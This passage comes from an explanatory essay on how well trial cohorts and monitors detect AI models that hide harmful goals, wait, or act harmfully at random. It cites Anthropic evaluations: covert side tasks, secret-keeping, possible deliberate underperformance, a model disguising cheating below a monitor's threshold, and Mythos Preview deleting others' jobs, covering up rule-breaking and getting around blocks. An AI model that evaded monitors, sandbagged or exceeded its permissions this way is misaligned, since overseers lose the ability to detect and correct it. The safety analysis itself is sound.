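In reply, Anthropic judged that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could not reliably hide harmful goals across a huge number of sessions. It thought it very unlikely that a model could be waiting to act on such goals without some intermediate failure revealing the risk. Limited inspections of the models' internal activity provided further reassurance.

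If this is right, the cohort becomes informative again. A model that let something slip in one session in 100,000 would have less than a 0.01% chance of completing a million independent sessions without a slip. To have an even chance of doing so, it would need to slip less than once in 1.4 million sessions. The monitor would also have to catch the slip, so its recall still matters.

Anthropic tested several abilities that such a model might need. In one test, it gave models a secret password and had an automated investigator try to extract it. None of the recent models reliably kept the secret over long conversations. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model had to complete a harmful side task without being noticed. Among attempts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did.

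These results are more reassuring about covert action than about waiting. A model that sabotages code has to hide what it is doing, whereas a waiting model can just do its job. Ordinary users also don't question a model about its secrets. But models usually start each session with no memory of the others, so a waiting model would have to reach the same decision millions of times.

Another weakness of the tests is that the model may recognise them. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably tell that the side tasks are evaluations, and it couldn't rule out that the model did badly on purpose. It considered this unlikely, partly because scores on those tasks had changed plausibly from one generation to the next. But Opus 4.6 was better than Mythos Preview at keeping the password, which Anthropic found surprising in a less capable model.

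Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) based its expectations about the models then in use partly on experience with earlier models. None of those had shown signs of dangerous, coherent goals after release, which suggests that the company's training tends not to produce them. In April, Anthropic still considered this record some evidence about Mythos Preview, but gave it less weight because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. It concluded with moderate confidence that the model had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk.

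After the break-ins came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty. The incidents showed that real use could reveal worse behaviour than the company's tests had, though they weren't evidence that a model had been waiting for a chance to misbehave.

A model's motives might also change after the trial. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises risk assessments that assume a model will keep the motives it has at the start of deployment. Even a trial that accurately measured the model's behaviour could then be misleading about the following months.

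### A model that acts at random

A model could act harmfully in a small, random share of sessions instead of waiting. This strategy is the easiest to detect with a random cohort because the failure rate stays constant, so a large enough cohort will probably include at least one harmful act.

Anthropic tested whether models could carry out this strategy by asking them to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 succeeded when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a long random identifier, and Anthropic told them how to use it. Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions, without such help, every model's rate fell to zero. The models often second-guessed themselves when their method indicated that they should act.

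Anthropic argues that a harmful model would probably attack more than once, partly because attacking exactly once is hard. If the model has many opportunities and attacks independently on each, its best chance of attacking exactly once comes from choosing a probability that produces one attack on average. Even then, there is a 37% chance of no attacks, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Anthropic adds the chances of none and of two or more, which total 63%, to conclude that the model would probably attack either never or at least twice. But if the model attacks at all, there is about a 58% chance that it attacks only once. Monitors would therefore often get only one chance to catch a model that chose this probability.

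### Evidence from outside the trial

Most failures developers have reported were neither strategic nor dependent on an event after the trial. ChatGPT's sycophancy, calculator hacking and Mythos Preview's deletion of other people's jobs all appeared in ordinary use. Even in the four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally covered up their rule-breaking, but monitoring of internal use found examples of that too. A cohort can therefore still catch many failures. However, the record is biased because it contains only the failures that somebody noticed.

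A developer can learn about the other failures by looking for their causes in the training data. Anthropic tested its training monitor on several datasets known to make models broadly misaligned, and it reliably detected all of them. It also caught about 90% of a set of realistic examples of cheating. When Mythos Preview could rewrite examples repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the kinds of cheating it disguised fell below the monitor's threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic expects narrow triggers deliberately planted in the data to be especially hard to catch.

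The model's internal activity is another source of evidence. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to predict almost perfectly when models like those in the sleeper-agent experiment were about to misbehave. The classifier might not work on a model whose harmful behaviour developed naturally.

Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal patterns that Mythos Preview associates with being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its tendencies to deceive people and seek power changed little. This is some evidence against a hidden change of behaviour outside tests, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose such a change.

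Some protections work even if the developer doesn't know whether a model is waiting to misbehave. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it with an ordinary command, whatever the date and whoever is asking. The developer can test that restriction by attacking it directly, and can keep it in place after full release. The restriction may still have a flaw that a capable model could exploit. Mythos Preview got around earlier versions of some of Anthropic's blocks.
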